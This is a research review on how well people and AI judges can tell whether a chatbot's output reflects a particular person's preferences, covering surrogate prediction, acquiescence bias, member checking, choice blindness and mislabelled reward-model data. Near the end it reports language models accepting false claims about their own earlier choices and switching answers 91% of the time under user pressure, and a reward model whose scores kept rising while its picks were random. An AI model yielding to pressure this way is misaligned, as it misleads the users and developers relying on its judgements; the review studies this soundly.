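*Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?* provides some evidence from a simpler task. GPT-4, now an old model, saw a sample of a patient's answers and predicted the patient's other choices between treatments. It was right about 70% of the time, much like human surrogates. In a test of different sample sizes, accuracy was 53% with five answers and 64% with ten, and then levelled off. The model did better when the treatments differed more obviously, but a human stand-in presumably needs the least help in those cases.

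Surrogates seem open to using a tool that predicts a patient's preferences. *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* reports interviews with 26 people who had made such decisions, 21 of whom supported using a predictor. But they wanted surrogates to keep control of the decision, and they worried that hospitals might use predictions to deny expensive care or that the predictions would be biased against minorities. The other five would not use one, because they had based their decisions on what was best for the patient rather than on what the patient would have wanted.

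### AI judges that agree with one another

Developers often use a language model as a judge without giving it information about any particular user. *User Perceptions vs. Proxy LLM Judges* (Wu, Kaushik and colleagues, 2025) tested such judges on 90 scenarios from PrivacyLens, a collection of everyday tasks that involve private information. GPT-5 wrote a reply for each scenario, such as an email that had to draw on confidential notes. At least five of the 94 American participants rated each reply for helpfulness and privacy. Five AI models, including GPT-5 itself, completed the same survey five times each.

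The participants agreed little with one another (0.36 on a kappa-like scale). The five AI models agreed much more (0.78), and each was even more consistent with itself when it repeated the survey. But the correlations between individual models' ratings and the participants' average ratings were only 0.24 to 0.68. Some of this gap is noise, because an average of about five people who disagree is imprecise.

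Noise doesn't explain every failure. In one scenario, Emily asks John for tips on finding a job, and GPT-5 writes John's reply, which discusses a friend's upcoming interview instead. Four of the five participants noticed that the reply didn't answer Emily, but all five models called it helpful in all 25 runs.

Judges who always agree can still be wrong, and as a group they can be less accurate than judges who often disagree. Suppose each of five judges is right about 70% of yes-or-no questions. If their errors are independent, any two of them agree only 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²), but the majority is right 84% of the time. If they all make the same errors, they always agree, but the majority is right only 70% of the time. Models trained on similar text may well share errors, so adding another model to a panel of them might not improve the verdict.

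The participants could disagree without being careless, because one question asked whether the reply respected their own privacy preferences, and the right answer to that can differ from person to person. When a message to a childcare support network included children's names, three participants objected and two thought it acceptable, so no judge, however good, could represent all five with a single score.

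### Predicting one person at a time

To judge for Ruth, a model needs information about her. In *Can LLM be a Personalized Judge?*, Dong, Hu and Collier (2024) gave models a short description of a real user and asked which of two answers the user would prefer. The models were right about 70% of the time, and less than 60% on some tasks. The researchers suggest that the descriptions often contained too little information to predict the choice.

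*PERSONAJUDGE* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2026) used people's earlier judgements instead. Its 32 trained annotators made 4,200 judgements about pairs of chatbot answers, half about which answer was more helpful and half about which was less harmful. They could also choose "neutral". Software logged their clicks and timings, and the annotators afterwards watched a replay of their session and explained their decisions aloud. The researchers then showed a language model between one and eight of a person's judgements and had it predict 60 of that person's other judgements.

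Across all the versions they tried, this raised accuracy over a generic judge by an average of 2.8 percentage points on harmlessness and 1.4 on helpfulness. The version they recommend gained 9.9 and 5.8 points, reaching accuracies of 58% and 56%. They chose it after seeing the results, so these gains are probably slightly overstated. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better.

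The researchers also checked whether the model was learning about the individual or just benefiting from seeing examples. When they replaced a person's judgements with someone else's, accuracy fell by 2.8 points on harmlessness and 4.4 points on helpfulness, which suggests that the model learned a little about the individual. However, it did not significantly outperform a rule that always predicts the person's most frequent answer.

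The hardest cases were the roughly one in five in which a person disagreed with the majority. The personalised judge got about 36% of these right, compared with 33% expected from random guessing among three options and none for a judge that copies the majority. People who often disagreed with the others were also harder to predict in general, although a group average is least adequate for them. The company hardly needs a personal stand-in for Ruth unless her tastes are unusual, in which case the stand-in will often be wrong about her.

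### Which information helps most

He et al. compared different kinds of information about the same people. The figures below are averages across four models and different numbers of examples.

| What the model saw of the person's earlier judgements | Accuracy on harmlessness | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (generic judge) | 45.2% | 49.6% |
| Choices | 48.9% | 50.1% |
| Choices and click records | 45.7% | 49.2% |
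| Choices, click records and spoken reasons | 46.9% | 51.0% |
| Choices and spoken reasons | 50.5% | 53.7% |

Stated reasons improved the predictions most, and click records made the predictions worse. A long pause could mean that someone was undecided between two answers or had stepped away. A reason such as "I chose this one because it didn't lecture me" can also help predict the person's next choice. The click records were raw lists of events, and a summary might have been more useful.

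Accuracy stopped improving noticeably after four examples, whereas in the GPT-4 study of patients it levelled off after about ten answers. No study has compared annotators' reasons with demographic descriptions or a relative's knowledge on the same task, but the medical results suggest why reasons might do better. Conversations about end-of-life care often stay general, while the annotators explained particular decisions of the same kind the model had to predict.

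On this evidence, the company should ask Ruth to compare several pairs of political answers and explain each choice, then give the stand-in both her choices and her explanations. But He and colleagues estimate that collecting reasons takes about five times as long per judgement as collecting click records. The explanations may also be partly rationalisations, because people gave them after deciding. The annotators never judged the same pair twice, so nobody knows how many of the remaining errors even a perfect stand-in could have avoided.

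## The tendency to agree when asked for approval

If no stand-in can judge reliably for Ruth, the company can go back to her and ask, "Does this reply represent your view?" She may say yes because it does, or because yes is the easiest answer. Survey researchers have argued for decades about what causes acquiescence, the tendency to agree regardless of the question.

People may agree because they want to finish quickly and agreeing takes the least thought. They may also defer to whoever wrote the statement, assuming the writer had a reason for putting it that way. Or acquiescence may be a stable personal style, so that the same people agree too readily in every survey they take.

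The company should care why people acquiesce. If they agree to save effort, acquiescence would depend mainly on how the company recruits its judges. If they agree out of deference, it would be worst among people who feel they owe the organisers something, which might include Ruth. If agreeing is a personal style, it should be about as common among the 500 as in any other random sample.

### Experiments with reversed questions

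Researchers usually test for acquiescence with a split-ballot experiment, which divides respondents at random and gives each group a different wording. One group might see "Pope Francis endorsed Donald Trump" and the other "Pope Francis did not endorse Donald Trump". If nobody acquiesced, the share of people calling the first statement true would be about the same as the share calling the second false. The gap between those two shares measures acquiescence.

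Cruz, Bouyamourn and Ornstein (2026), in *Survey Quality and Acquiescence Bias*, reanalysed an American experiment of this kind from 2020 and repeated it twice in 2025. The gap averaged about 15 percentage points in the original. In 2025 it was about 12 points on the same online survey panel, but only 5 on a better one.

In the 2020 data, people who reported a postgraduate degree acquiesced most, although earlier research, including the sociologists Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser's *Questions and Answers in Attitude Surveys* (1981), had found the most educated least prone to it. The pattern recurred on the original panel but not on the better one. Cruz and colleagues conclude that some people on the original panel were inattentive or had lied about their degrees. On that panel, the link with education was more than four times as strong among people who failed every attention check as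 among those who passed them all. The link remained even among those who passed, so attention checks alone don't solve the problem.

They also tested whether educated people agreed out of deference, because they half-remembered an old controversy and trusted the researchers on the details. If so, the effect should have faded for recent, famous stories, but it didn't. When asked about a 2024 rumour that immigrants in Springfield, Ohio, were eating pets, self-described postgraduates on the poorer panel still showed a gap of nearly 25 points. Political knowledge was also unrelated to acquiescence.

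Low effort also explains the most extreme cases. Mercer (2026), in *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, analysed a survey of 11,114 American adults who had signed up online. Seven per cent answered yes to at least 10 of 15 yes-or-no questions. The share fell to 1% after Mercer removed everyone who claimed to have done something practically impossible, such as visiting the International Space Station or using a social network the researchers had made up. Before this screening, the share was 10% among people who said they were under 30 and 13% among those who said they were Hispanic, but Mercer warns that insincere respondents often falsely claim these identities.

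Some questions show no acquiescence. *Response Order and Response Balance Effects Experiments* (Smith, 2009) reports results from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of Americans. Some respondents were asked whether doctors "should be allowed" to end the life of an incurable patient who asks for it, and others whether doctors "should or should not be allowed" to do so. If people were saying yes out of habit, mentioning the alternative should have reduced support, but support rose from 66% to 71%, a barely significant difference. A question about whether a policeman may ever hit a man gave a similar result. Putting "strongly disagree" first in a question about birth control for teenagers made no meaningful difference.

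People have usually heard arguments about euthanasia and the police before a survey asks about these topics. Few have considered what a paragraph about rent caps would need to contain to represent their view, so they may be more likely to say yes to Ruth's question simply because yes is the easy answer.

### Recovering the true share

A reversed question can also correct the company's figures. Suppose the reply represents 60% of the people asked. If a fifth of the other 40% say yes anyway, measured approval will be 68%, which is 8 points too high.

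The company asks a random half of the people the opposite question, "Does this reply fail to represent your view?" Now 40% should say yes, but a fifth of the other 60% also say yes, which adds 12 points and makes 52%. Without acquiescence, the shares saying yes to the two questions would sum to 100%. They sum to 120%, and the extra 20 points are the acquiescence rate.

Let t be the true share and a the acquiescence rate. The share answering yes is y₁ = t + a(1 − t) for the original question and y₂ = (1 − t) + at for the reversed one. Adding them gives y₁ + y₂ = 1 + a, so a is 0.68 + 0.52 − 1, or 0.20. The true share is then t = (y₁ − a)/(1 − a) = 0.48/0.80, or 60%.

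The correction works because, in this model, every "no" is sincere. On the original question, 32% of people answer no, all of them people the reply doesn't represent. On the reversed question, 48% answer no, all of them people it does represent. The true share of people represented is therefore 48 / (48 + 32), or 60%.

This relies on several assumptions:

- The two halves must be alike apart from the wording. Random assignment ensures this on average, but with 250 people in each half, the margin of error on the 60% is still about 5 points.
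- The questions must be exact opposites. Someone who feels half represented might honestly say no to both, which would hide some acquiescence.
- The acquiescence rate must be the same for both wordings. If acquiescence instead moves both results by the same number of points, the true share is midway between 68% (yes to the original) and 48% (no to the reversed question), or 58%.
- Nobody may answer at random. If a fifth of people tossed a coin and the rest were honest, the two yes shares would be 58% and 42%. They sum to exactly 100%, so the formula would find nothing wrong and report 58% instead of 60%.

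The choice between the two models of acquiescence matters more when approval is very high. In *Bias in patient satisfaction surveys*, Dunsch, Evans and colleagues randomly gave more than 2,200 Nigerian patients either positive or negative statements about their care. Satisfaction was 95% among patients given positive statements and 87% among those given negative ones. The World Bank's *Pitfalls of Patient Satisfaction Surveys and How to Avoid Them* reports that, in the same experiment, 88% agreed that laboratory fees were reasonable, but only 69% disagreed that they were too expensive.

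People acquiesce to negative statements too, so the 87% may be too low. If 8% of those who should disagree agree anyway, true satisfaction is almost 95%, and the figure from the positive statements was nearly right. If acquiescence moves both figures equally, true satisfaction is 91%. The experiment shows that wording affects the answers, but not how satisfied the patients were.

A reversed question cannot detect politeness, because someone who wants to please the company will say yes to "represents your view" and no to "fails to represent your view", and the formula will count both answers as real approval.

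### Whether preference-givers agree more than others

Acquiescence affects peers as well as the people whose preferences the company used. If both groups acquiesce at the same rate, the difference between them looks smaller, but acquiescence can't create or reverse a difference. Suppose the reply represents 60% of preference-givers and 50% of peers, and 20% of the people it doesn't represent in each group approve it anyway. Approval is then 68% among preference-givers and 60% among peers, so the real difference of 10 points appears as 8.

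Unequal rates of agreement by default can create a false difference between the groups. If the reply truly represents 60% of each group, but 30% of the preference-givers it doesn't represent approve anyway, compared with 10% of such peers, measured approval would be 72% and 64%. The company would then see an 8-point advantage that doesn't exist.

There are reasons to expect people who supplied preferences to be more agreeable than other judges. They have dealt with the organisers before and may not want to disappoint them, or may hope for another paid invitation. They may also want to seem consistent, and so approve a reply that the company says is based on their answers.

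Research on courtesy comes mostly from clinics, where patients may hesitate to criticise staff who are still nearby. The World Bank's article reports that satisfaction in Paraguay fell by 40% when interviewers waited a few days and asked patients at home. But by then patients also knew whether the treatment had worked.

Jiwani, Mutua and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing courtesy reporting bias in facility-based surveys on person-centred maternity care*, expected to find the same thing among women who had recently given birth in Nairobi and Lusaka. They interviewed 345 women in clinics and 503 by phone, and scored from 0 to 100 how respectful and responsive the women said their care had been. In Nairobi, the average score was 70.2 in clinics and 69.3 by phone. In Lusaka, it was 56.8 in clinics and 57.5 by phone. Neither difference was significant. The study was large enough to detect differences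 of about four points but could have missed smaller ones, and all the women, including those interviewed by phone, had first met the researchers in a clinic. Two earlier Kenyan studies did find higher scores in clinics.

All these patients were judging care they had received. None of the studies compares people who helped to shape a service with people who didn't, so the findings only make it plausible that Ruth would be more courteous than a stranger.

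The evidence on payment is also indirect. In Mercer, about half of the respondents agreed to give their name and address, and 12% of them answered yes to at least 10 of the 15 questions, compared with 3% of those who declined. A company that plans to return to the people who supplied preferences needs their contact details, and on a panel like this one, the people who provide them are more likely to be bogus respondents.

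Wanting to be consistent could make Ruth stricter as well as more lenient. If she remembers asking for equal space, she may feel obliged to object when one paragraph is longer than the other, even if she no longer minds.

Recruitment could easily matter more than any of these motives. The company drew its 500 people at random. In an earlier survey that Mercer describes, 1% to 2% of people on randomly recruited panels answered yes to at least 10 of 16 yes-or-no questions, compared with 8% of those who had signed up online. If the company now hires peers from a cheap online panel, they may be more prone to agree by default than Ruth's group. Cruz and colleagues found in 2025 that about 12% of people on the poorer panel acquiesced, compared with 5% on the better one. At those rates, if the true share who approve is 60%, measured approval would be 65% among the peers and 62% among the preference-givers.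 The company should recruit both groups the same way, or at least give half of each group the reversed question.

### When participants check what researchers wrote about them

Researchers who work with interviews have asked a version of Ruth's question since the 1980s. In "member checking", they show participants a transcript of their interview or an analysis of it and ask whether it is right.

Participants seldom object when researchers ask them to check findings. *Member checking* (Birt, Scott and colleagues, 2016) describes a study of 63 people with melanoma, a skin cancer. After analysing the interviews, the researchers posted a four-page summary to 50 of the participants, with quotations and space for comments. Twenty-eight sent it back, and almost all of them agreed with it. The researchers had planned to redo any part of the analysis that people rejected, but never needed to.

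The researchers had tried to make disagreement easy by calling the findings interim in the covering letter and asking what people would change. But one question was whether people "sometimes seem to think" that a change in their skin isn't serious enough for a doctor. A participant could truthfully agree without ever having thought so themselves.

More recent studies report similar results. In *Differentiated instruction in EFL classrooms*, 18 of 20 teachers and teacher educators approved their transcripts unchanged, and the 12 who read summaries of the themes asked for no substantial revision. In *The psychological process and support needs of HIV-positive individuals*, 12 of 15 approved theirs unchanged and the other three made small clarifications. Only 7 of the 31 participants in *Digital Health Needs of Women With Postpartum Depression* accepted the offer to check, and their corrections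 did not change the analysis.

In *Interviewee Transcript Review*, Hagens, Dobrow and Chafe (2009) sent interview transcripts to 51 senior figures in Canadian health care, who had less reason than patients to defer to researchers, and counted the changes they made. Twenty-two replied, and 16 of them made a total of 342 changes. Of these, 204 only tidied the grammar or wording, 39 corrected the transcription, and 43 added something new. Seven people deleted statements, including two who deleted particularly important or controversial ones. Some admitted they hadn't read the transcript carefully.

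People who were asked to check their interview transcripts improved them, and most of the revised transcripts no longer matched what the person had said. If the company shows Ruth her old survey answer and invites corrections, she may send back what she wishes she had written, which is no use for judging whether outputs are faithful to her original answer.

The high rates of agreement could mean that the researchers had understood people correctly, that the participants were being polite, or that they had barely looked. None of these studies gave participants an account that the researchers knew to be wrong, so we can't tell from the rates which explanation is right. Birt and colleagues report a concern that patients may accept a researcher's account of them much as they accept a doctor's decision. They add that disagreeing may be harder face to face. Thomas reviewed the literature on member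 checks and found little evidence that they improve findings, though they can be useful for getting permission to quote people or when researchers can't guarantee anonymity.

Defenders of member checking reply that the problem is how it is done. Birt and colleagues want researchers to plan for disagreement and to report how many people responded and what they said. *The dual meaning of trustworthiness*, an essay about a researcher and a participant who went through the process together, defends the practice even when it reveals conflict.

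Madill and Sullivan (2017), in *Mirrors, Portraits and Member Checking*, examine conversations in which researchers discussed their analyses with participants, and argue that the awkward moments can be productive. Tom, the subject of a psychoanalytic case study about masculinity, doubted whether so few interviews could have revealed his unconscious, and wondered if the researcher was reading too much into them. He was also pleased to have contributed, but uncomfortable at seeing his issues exposed. Jane, a medical student, thought that some of her original answers had been knee-jerk reactions. Madill and Sullivan chose difficult moments on purpose, so their examples don't show how common such doubts are. But a yes-or-no form would not have captured Tom's opinion, and he might well have ticked yes.

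### Questions without an easy yes

The simplest remedy is to add "or not" to the question, but there's little reason to expect much from it. In experiments, Smith found no sign that mentioning the negative answer reduces agreement. Schuman and Presser had earlier compared a question about whether marijuana should be legal, "or not", with a longer one that spelled out both sides, and found no significant difference.

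Neutral wording matters more. If the company begins with "We changed our chatbot to reflect what you told us", it suggests the answer. The polling company YouGov found that Britons' support for leaving the European Convention on Human Rights was 18 points higher when the question was worded to favour leaving than when it was neutral.

Reversing the question for half the people corrects the group's result but not any individual's. Ruth sees only one version, so the company still can't tell whether her yes was sincere.

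Forced-choice questions avoid this problem because people can't answer them with "yes". Cruz and colleagues recommend showing people both versions of a statement and asking which is more likely to be true. Ruth could choose between "This reply treats both sides fairly" and "This reply favours one side". Careless people may still pick whichever option comes first, as Mercer notes they tend to do online, so the company should randomise the order. Careless answers will then add noise to the result without favouring either option.

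Ruth could also choose between two replies, or rank several, as OpenAI's participants did. Neither task gives her a statement to agree with, and ranking four replies produces six pairwise comparisons. But she may still reject the reply she ranks first, so a company can't rely on rankings alone to find out whether its chatbot is good enough.

Even a sincere yes may mean little if the output is vague enough to suit everyone. A task that forces a trade-off makes it harder for a vague output to win approval. Anthis and colleagues turned to budgets after their simulated people were too easily satisfied with policies written in prose. The company could ask Ruth to divide 200 words among the case for a rent cap, the case against it and a recommendation, then compare her division with the chatbot's reply. If she wants a longer recommendation, she has to take words from one of the two sides. This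 works only for features that the company can count, and a reply with the proportions she chose could still seem condescending to her.

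## Whether people recognise their own preferences

Ruth's approval gives the company more information than a stranger's only if she can tell her own view from somebody else's. She could fail in three ways. She might accept a reply that departs from what she asked for because she doesn't notice the difference. She might accept one so general that it would suit almost anybody. Or she might approve of a reply because it uses her own phrases, even if it doesn't do what she wanted. Each is a recognition bias, an error in judging an output that comes from seeing one's own view in it, or wrongly thinking one does.

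### Faces that people had not chosen

In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) used a card trick to test whether people notice when they get something they didn't choose. An experimenter held up photographs of two women, and participants pointed to the one they found more attractive. The experimenter put the photographs face down, slid one across the table and sometimes asked why the participant had chosen it. Each of the 120 participants saw 15 pairs. For three of the pairs, the experimenter had hidden a copy of the other face behind each photograph, and handed over the face the participant had turned down.

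Participants noticed only 46 of 354 swaps (13%) at once. Including swaps they said afterwards that they had noticed, the figure was at most 26%. Swaps between dissimilar faces were no easier to spot. People noticed more often when they had unlimited time to choose, but still missed most of the swaps. *Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness* reports a later experiment in which 60 people noticed 34% of swaps between neutral faces and 18% of swaps between sad ones, again including those they mentioned only afterwards.

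Johansson and colleagues call this "choice blindness". People explained choices they hadn't made with as much confidence, detail and emotion as their real ones. Some mentioned features that only the wrong face had. Others described the face they had picked, for example by praising a smile while holding a picture of a solemn woman.

### Opinions that changed sides

Few people care much which of two strangers is better looking, but Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) tried a similar trick with moral opinions in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*. They asked 160 people walking through a park in Sweden to rate 12 statements from 1 ("completely disagree") to 9 ("completely agree"). Some rated statements of general principle, and others rated statements about issues then in the news.

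The original statements were on a slip of paper attached to the first page. When people folded the page behind the clipboard, the slip stuck to the back of the clipboard and exposed different versions underneath. Someone who had agreed that large-scale state monitoring of email should be forbidden now seemed to have agreed that it should be permitted. The researchers then asked each person to read out and explain three answers, two of which now meant the opposite.

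People corrected 41% of the reversals on the spot (34% for principles and 49% for current issues). But 69% of participants let at least one reversal stand, and 53% argued clearly for the opposite of their original view at least once. People noticed reversals more often when their original ratings were more extreme, but they still missed 31% when their answer was at the very end of the scale. People who described their moral opinions as strong were no better at noticing reversals than anyone else.

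The participants had good reason to trust the form because they had filled it in minutes before. The experimenter also read each answer back as a question beginning "so you do agree" or "so you don't agree", which encourages a yes. Some of the errors may come from this tendency to agree, although that alone wouldn't explain why so many people could argue for the other side. If the company wrongly tells Ruth that she asked for short replies, she may believe it and explain why she likes them short.

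### Annotators who defended the wrong answer

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tested choice blindness on the kind of task that supplies data for reward models. Fifty people recruited through Prolific, an online platform for paid research, each compared 20 pairs of AI responses and picked the better one. On half of the trials, they then had to explain their choice while looking at a single response under a heading that said they had selected it. In four of these trials, the response shown was the one they had rejected.

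The participants objected to 18 of the 200 swaps, so 91% went undetected, with a margin of error of about four points. Thirty-nine of the 50 people missed all four of their swaps. One participant had picked an answer that explained how the planet Venus came to be linked with Lucifer. When the screen showed the other answer, which said that Lucifer was a planet, they praised it for being "specific and accurate".

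| What the explanation contained | Swaps | Share |
|---|---|---|
| An objection that this was not the response chosen | 18 | 9% |
| Details from the response the person had really chosen | 69 | 34.5% |
| Details from the substitute | 42 | 21% |
| Only vague comments, such as "Good response. I like it" | 71 | 35.5% |

These explanations make the headline figure less dramatic. Only about a fifth clearly show someone defending the substitute. More of them describe the response the person had actually picked, even though it was no longer on the screen.

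The study was also small, and its design made swaps hard to catch. Participants couldn't see the two responses side by side when they wrote their explanations, whereas professional platforms often keep both in view. Two AI raters judged whether each participant had noticed, and they counted only explicit statements that the response was the wrong one, so someone who suddenly criticised "their" choice counted as not noticing. The raters agreed perfectly, which suggests the rule was easy to apply, but they could still have missed participants who noticed.

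Many of the choices may also have been close, leaving participants with only weak preferences to recognise later. Participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

### People who notice and say nothing

Choice blindness experiments usually rely on people to say when they notice a swap, but some may notice and keep quiet. In Wu's study, 11 participants objected to at least one swap, and nine more described the swaps only in a questionnaire afterwards.

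In *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) tested directly whether people notice a swapped choice without saying so. They asked people to choose between pairs of pictures on a computer, swapped eight of their choices and measured their pupils, which widen when people are surprised. Afterwards, the researchers revealed the trick and asked participants which choices had been swapped. The first experiment used colour photographs and had 41 participants, and the second used black-and-white faces and had 23.

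Participants' pupils widened more after swaps than after ordinary trials, even when they didn't report the swap. They later identified 135 of the 206 swaps they had not reported, or 65.5%. Some had assumed they had pressed the wrong key. Nine of the ten people in the first experiment who never reported a swap thought the swaps were part of the experiment.

The two experiments behind the combined figure had very different results. People identified 115 of 138 unreported swaps of colour photographs but only 20 of 68 unreported swaps of faces, the material used in the original study. Forgetting could explain some of the failures, and guessing could explain some of the successes. Grassi and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not fully apply to experiments that use sleight of hand. Hall and colleagues had considered whether their participants noticed swaps without saying so, but thought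 it unlikely because participants seemed truly surprised when they learned of the trick.

People often seem to notice a change without saying so, though how often probably depends on the material. The company would mistakenly record Ruth's approval whether she missed the change or was too polite to mention it. But the two cases need different remedies, because a button marked "This isn't what I asked for" would help only people who notice the change and hesitate to complain.

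### What wrong labels do to a reward model

In ordinary labelling, the annotator's first choice goes into the training data and nobody swaps it afterwards, so Wu's 91% is not the share of labels that are wrong. It does suggest that annotators might not catch errors in the record of their choices. Wu cites one such error, a scoring bug in UltraFeedback, a widely used set of comparisons. Nobody found the bug until months after the data came out, and correcting it changed the preferred response in nearly half of the examples.

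To measure the damage such errors could do, Wu trained reward models on about 160,000 comparisons after reversing some of the labels at random. Reversed labels mostly shrink the better answer's lead. Suppose answer A leads by one point, so people prefer it 73% of the time. If 20% of the labels are wrong, people will appear to prefer A only 0.73 × 0.8 + 0.27 × 0.2, or about 64%, of the time, which corresponds to a lead of 0.57 points. A still leads, so a test that only checks which answer the model prefers will barely detect the change.

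Wu's results fit this arithmetic. Reversing about a sixth of the labels halved the average lead in a model with 86 million parameters, while a model with 2 billion required reversing about a third. Yet the smaller model's accuracy at picking the preferred answer fell by only 0.9 percentage points when 10% of labels were wrong, and by 4.5 points when 30% were. The models that companies use are usually larger than both and may be less affected by wrong labels.

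Errors did far more damage when Wu concentrated them on close comparisons than on clear ones. This matters because Hall and colleagues found that people miss reversals more often when their opinions are moderate.

Wu then had the reward models choose the best of up to 64 answers. With half the labels reversed, the choices were no better than random, as expected when labels contain no information. But the reward model's own scores kept rising as it had more answers to choose from, so a developer who watched only those scores would have thought the selection was working.

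AI judges have related weaknesses. Wu told 15 language models, most of them now much weaker than the best models, that they had preferred the response they had rejected. Nine almost always objected, while the other six accepted the claim in 4% to 33% of cases. One of the nine, DeepSeek-R1, accepted it 1.5% of the time when its earlier reasons were still in the conversation, but 52% of the time when it had stated only its choice. When a user described the choice correctly but urged the model to reconsider, the typical model switched its choice 91% of the time. An AI stand-in for Ruth would need access to her answer and its own earlier reasoning, with no hint of the verdict the company hopes for.

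### Descriptions that fit everyone

People can approve of an output that is merely vague. In *The Fallacy of Personal Validation* (1949), Forer gave 39 psychology students a questionnaire about their interests and ambitions. A week later, each student received a typed personality sketch with their name on it. All the sketches were identical, and most of their 13 statements came from an astrology book.

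The students gave the sketch an average of 4.3 out of 5 for how well it described them. They marked an average of 10.2 of the 13 statements as true, and all but one accepted "You have a tendency to be critical of yourself".

The students may well have been right, because most people are critical of themselves at times. In *The 'Barnum Effect' in Personality Assessment*, a review of later experiments, Dickson and Kelly (1985) argue that people accept many such statements because the statements are true of them. The students' mistake was to conclude that the questionnaire had revealed something about them in particular.

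The finding has held up well. Dickson and Kelly report that people usually rate a general description as more accurate if researchers say it is "for you", and prefer flattering descriptions to unflattering ones. More recently, in *The influence of algorithms on political and dating decisions*, an algorithm gave every participant the same "personalised" report, and participants rated its accuracy at 6.7 on average on a scale from 1 to 9. Users of the chatbot DeepSeek also report that it tells fortunes with eerie accuracy. *Divination by Prompt* (2026) attributes this partly to vague statements and partly to people posting about successes more readily than failures.

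The company might show each of the 500 people a summary of his or her own answer. "You want the chatbot to respect different opinions while still being useful" would probably satisfy both Ruth and someone who wants a straight answer. Suppose that 90% of people would accept a summary of their own answer and 85% would accept a summary of somebody else's. If the company had mistakenly sent half of the people someone else's summary, Ruth's yes would raise the chance that hers was the right one from 50% to only 51% (0.90/(0.90 + 0.85)). If only 30% would accept someone else's summary, her yes would raise it to 75%.

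The danger may be greater when an AI model writes the summaries or acts for people. *The Basic B*** Effect* (2025) reports that using AI agents makes people's choices less distinctive and less varied.

Asking people whether a description is specific to them, as well as whether it is accurate, can help. Dickson and Kelly describe experiments in which people rated a general description as accurate but, when researchers asked directly, recognised that it didn't capture them as individuals. In one, people rated the general description as more accurate than genuine results from a personality test, though less individual. A company that asked only about accuracy could therefore choose a vague summary over a faithful one.

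Forer also concluded that people are more easily misled when they judge a whole sketch than when they judge its statements one by one. The most critical student accepted only five of the 13 statements and rated the sketch 2 out of 5, but still rated the questionnaire 4. Ruth's answers about each claim in a summary would be more informative than one verdict on the whole summary.

### People who reject their own arguments

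Ruth might also favour a reply because it sounds like her. In *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2016) tested how people respond to their own words when they think someone else wrote them. They had 237 people in the United States solve five logic problems online and write a reason for each answer. The participants then saw each problem again with an answer and argument supposedly from someone else, and could change their own answer.

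For one problem, the answer and argument presented as another person's were the participant's own, and the screen showed a different answer as the participant's. About half of the participants said afterwards that they had noticed. Of those who hadn't, 56% rejected their own argument. In a second experiment with 174 people, the figure was 58%.

The participants' scepticism made them more accurate. They rejected about two thirds of their own arguments for wrong answers, compared with just over 40% of those for right ones. They had been much less critical when writing the arguments. In the second experiment, participants gave a quick answer and then their reasons. On the problem that the researchers later manipulated, only 23 of 164 people changed their answer when they had to justify it.

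This doesn't prove that people judge an argument more harshly just because they think a stranger wrote it. The trick changed both the apparent author and the side participants thought they were on, and people tend to look harder for flaws in an argument against their own position. Discover magazine also pointed out that the participants who noticed the trick, whom the researchers excluded, tended to have done well on the problems, so some of the rest may not have been paying attention. The study also used logic problems, which have right answers, unlike Ruth's question about rent caps.

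Still, the experiments are evidence that people don't strongly favour their own wording when they don't know it is theirs. More than half of those who didn't notice the trick rejected sentences they had written minutes earlier. The experiments don't rule out a weaker preference, because the main comparison was not with equally good arguments in a stranger's words.

People's beliefs about a text's source may matter more than its wording. People rate a text more highly when it is labelled "for you", even if everyone gets the same text. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* (Taya, Gupta and colleagues, 2014) describes earlier studies in which people liked an option more after researchers led them to believe they had chosen it. Grassi and colleagues suspect that some of those people had knowingly changed their minds. None of these experiments compared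 two AI replies with the same content, one in the judge's own words and one in someone else's, so they can't show how much Ruth's phrases would increase approval.

### Which way the errors push

An output looks more faithful than it is when people miss a departure from their wishes or accept a description that fits everybody. It can also look more faithful when they recognise their own words. For example, a reply might begin "I'll give both sides equal room" and then spend four sentences on the case for a rent cap and one on the case against. Ruth might still like it because she remembers the phrase from her survey answer. An evaluator who had never seen that answer wouldn't have this reason to approve.

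People can also reject preferences that are their own. If the company rewords Ruth's rule as an instruction to "represent competing positions proportionately", she may not recognise it and may say that nobody listened to her. Vogel, Hall and colleagues (2024), in *The right face at the wrong place*, found that people confidently rejected an outcome they had wanted when they reached it through an incorrect action. Ruth might also find her own survey answer unconvincing if she doesn't know it is hers, as many of Trouche and colleagues' participants did with their own arguments.

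On balance, people probably overestimate how faithfully outputs honour the preferences they supplied. A company usually tells them that it has used their answers, which encourages them to see their views in the result. But no single correction would suit every study, because the size of the error depends on how vague the output is and how closely it copies people's wording.

### Paraphrases, decoys and the original answer

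To measure how much approval a reply gains by repeating people's own phrases, the company could show a random half of them that reply and the other half a paraphrase. If 75% approve of the first and 65% of the second, the wording accounts for 10 percentage points. The comparison depends on the paraphrase keeping the same meaning. "Equal room" and "equal respect" could lead to quite different replies about rents, so someone who doesn't know which reply the company hopes people will prefer should check that the two match. Paraphrasing doesn't make a vague reply specific or help Ruth remember what she asked for.

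Decoys are outputs that the company knows don't match the person's answer. A summary of somebody else's views tests whether people will accept any summary that is general enough. Those views should be from someone who disagrees with Ruth, because about two thirds of the 500 want roughly what she wants, and a summary of their answers could also be true of her. A reply that does the opposite of what she asked tests whether she is comparing it with her wishes at all.

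The company could also show people two summaries and ask which one it had written from their answers. People who can't tell should guess right half the time, so if 80% choose correctly, about 60% recognised their own summary and the other 40% were guessing. But people might recognise a phrase rather than the idea, so the company should paraphrase both summaries first.

Showing people their original answers beside the output would help most with memory. Johansson, Hall and Sikström swapped the pictures people had chosen and then tested their memory. Participants often remembered the wrong picture as their own choice. Three weeks after Forer told his students about the trick, he asked them to recall their ratings. Of the 16 who had given the sketch full marks, eight remembered giving it less.

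If Ruth has her survey form in front of her, she can check the reply against what she wrote, as a stand-in would. But the form may make her favour a reply that copies its words, and it won't help if her answer was vague. Seeing the form also steers her towards judging whether the reply matches it, so the company should first ask whether she is satisfied with the reply now, and only then show her the form.

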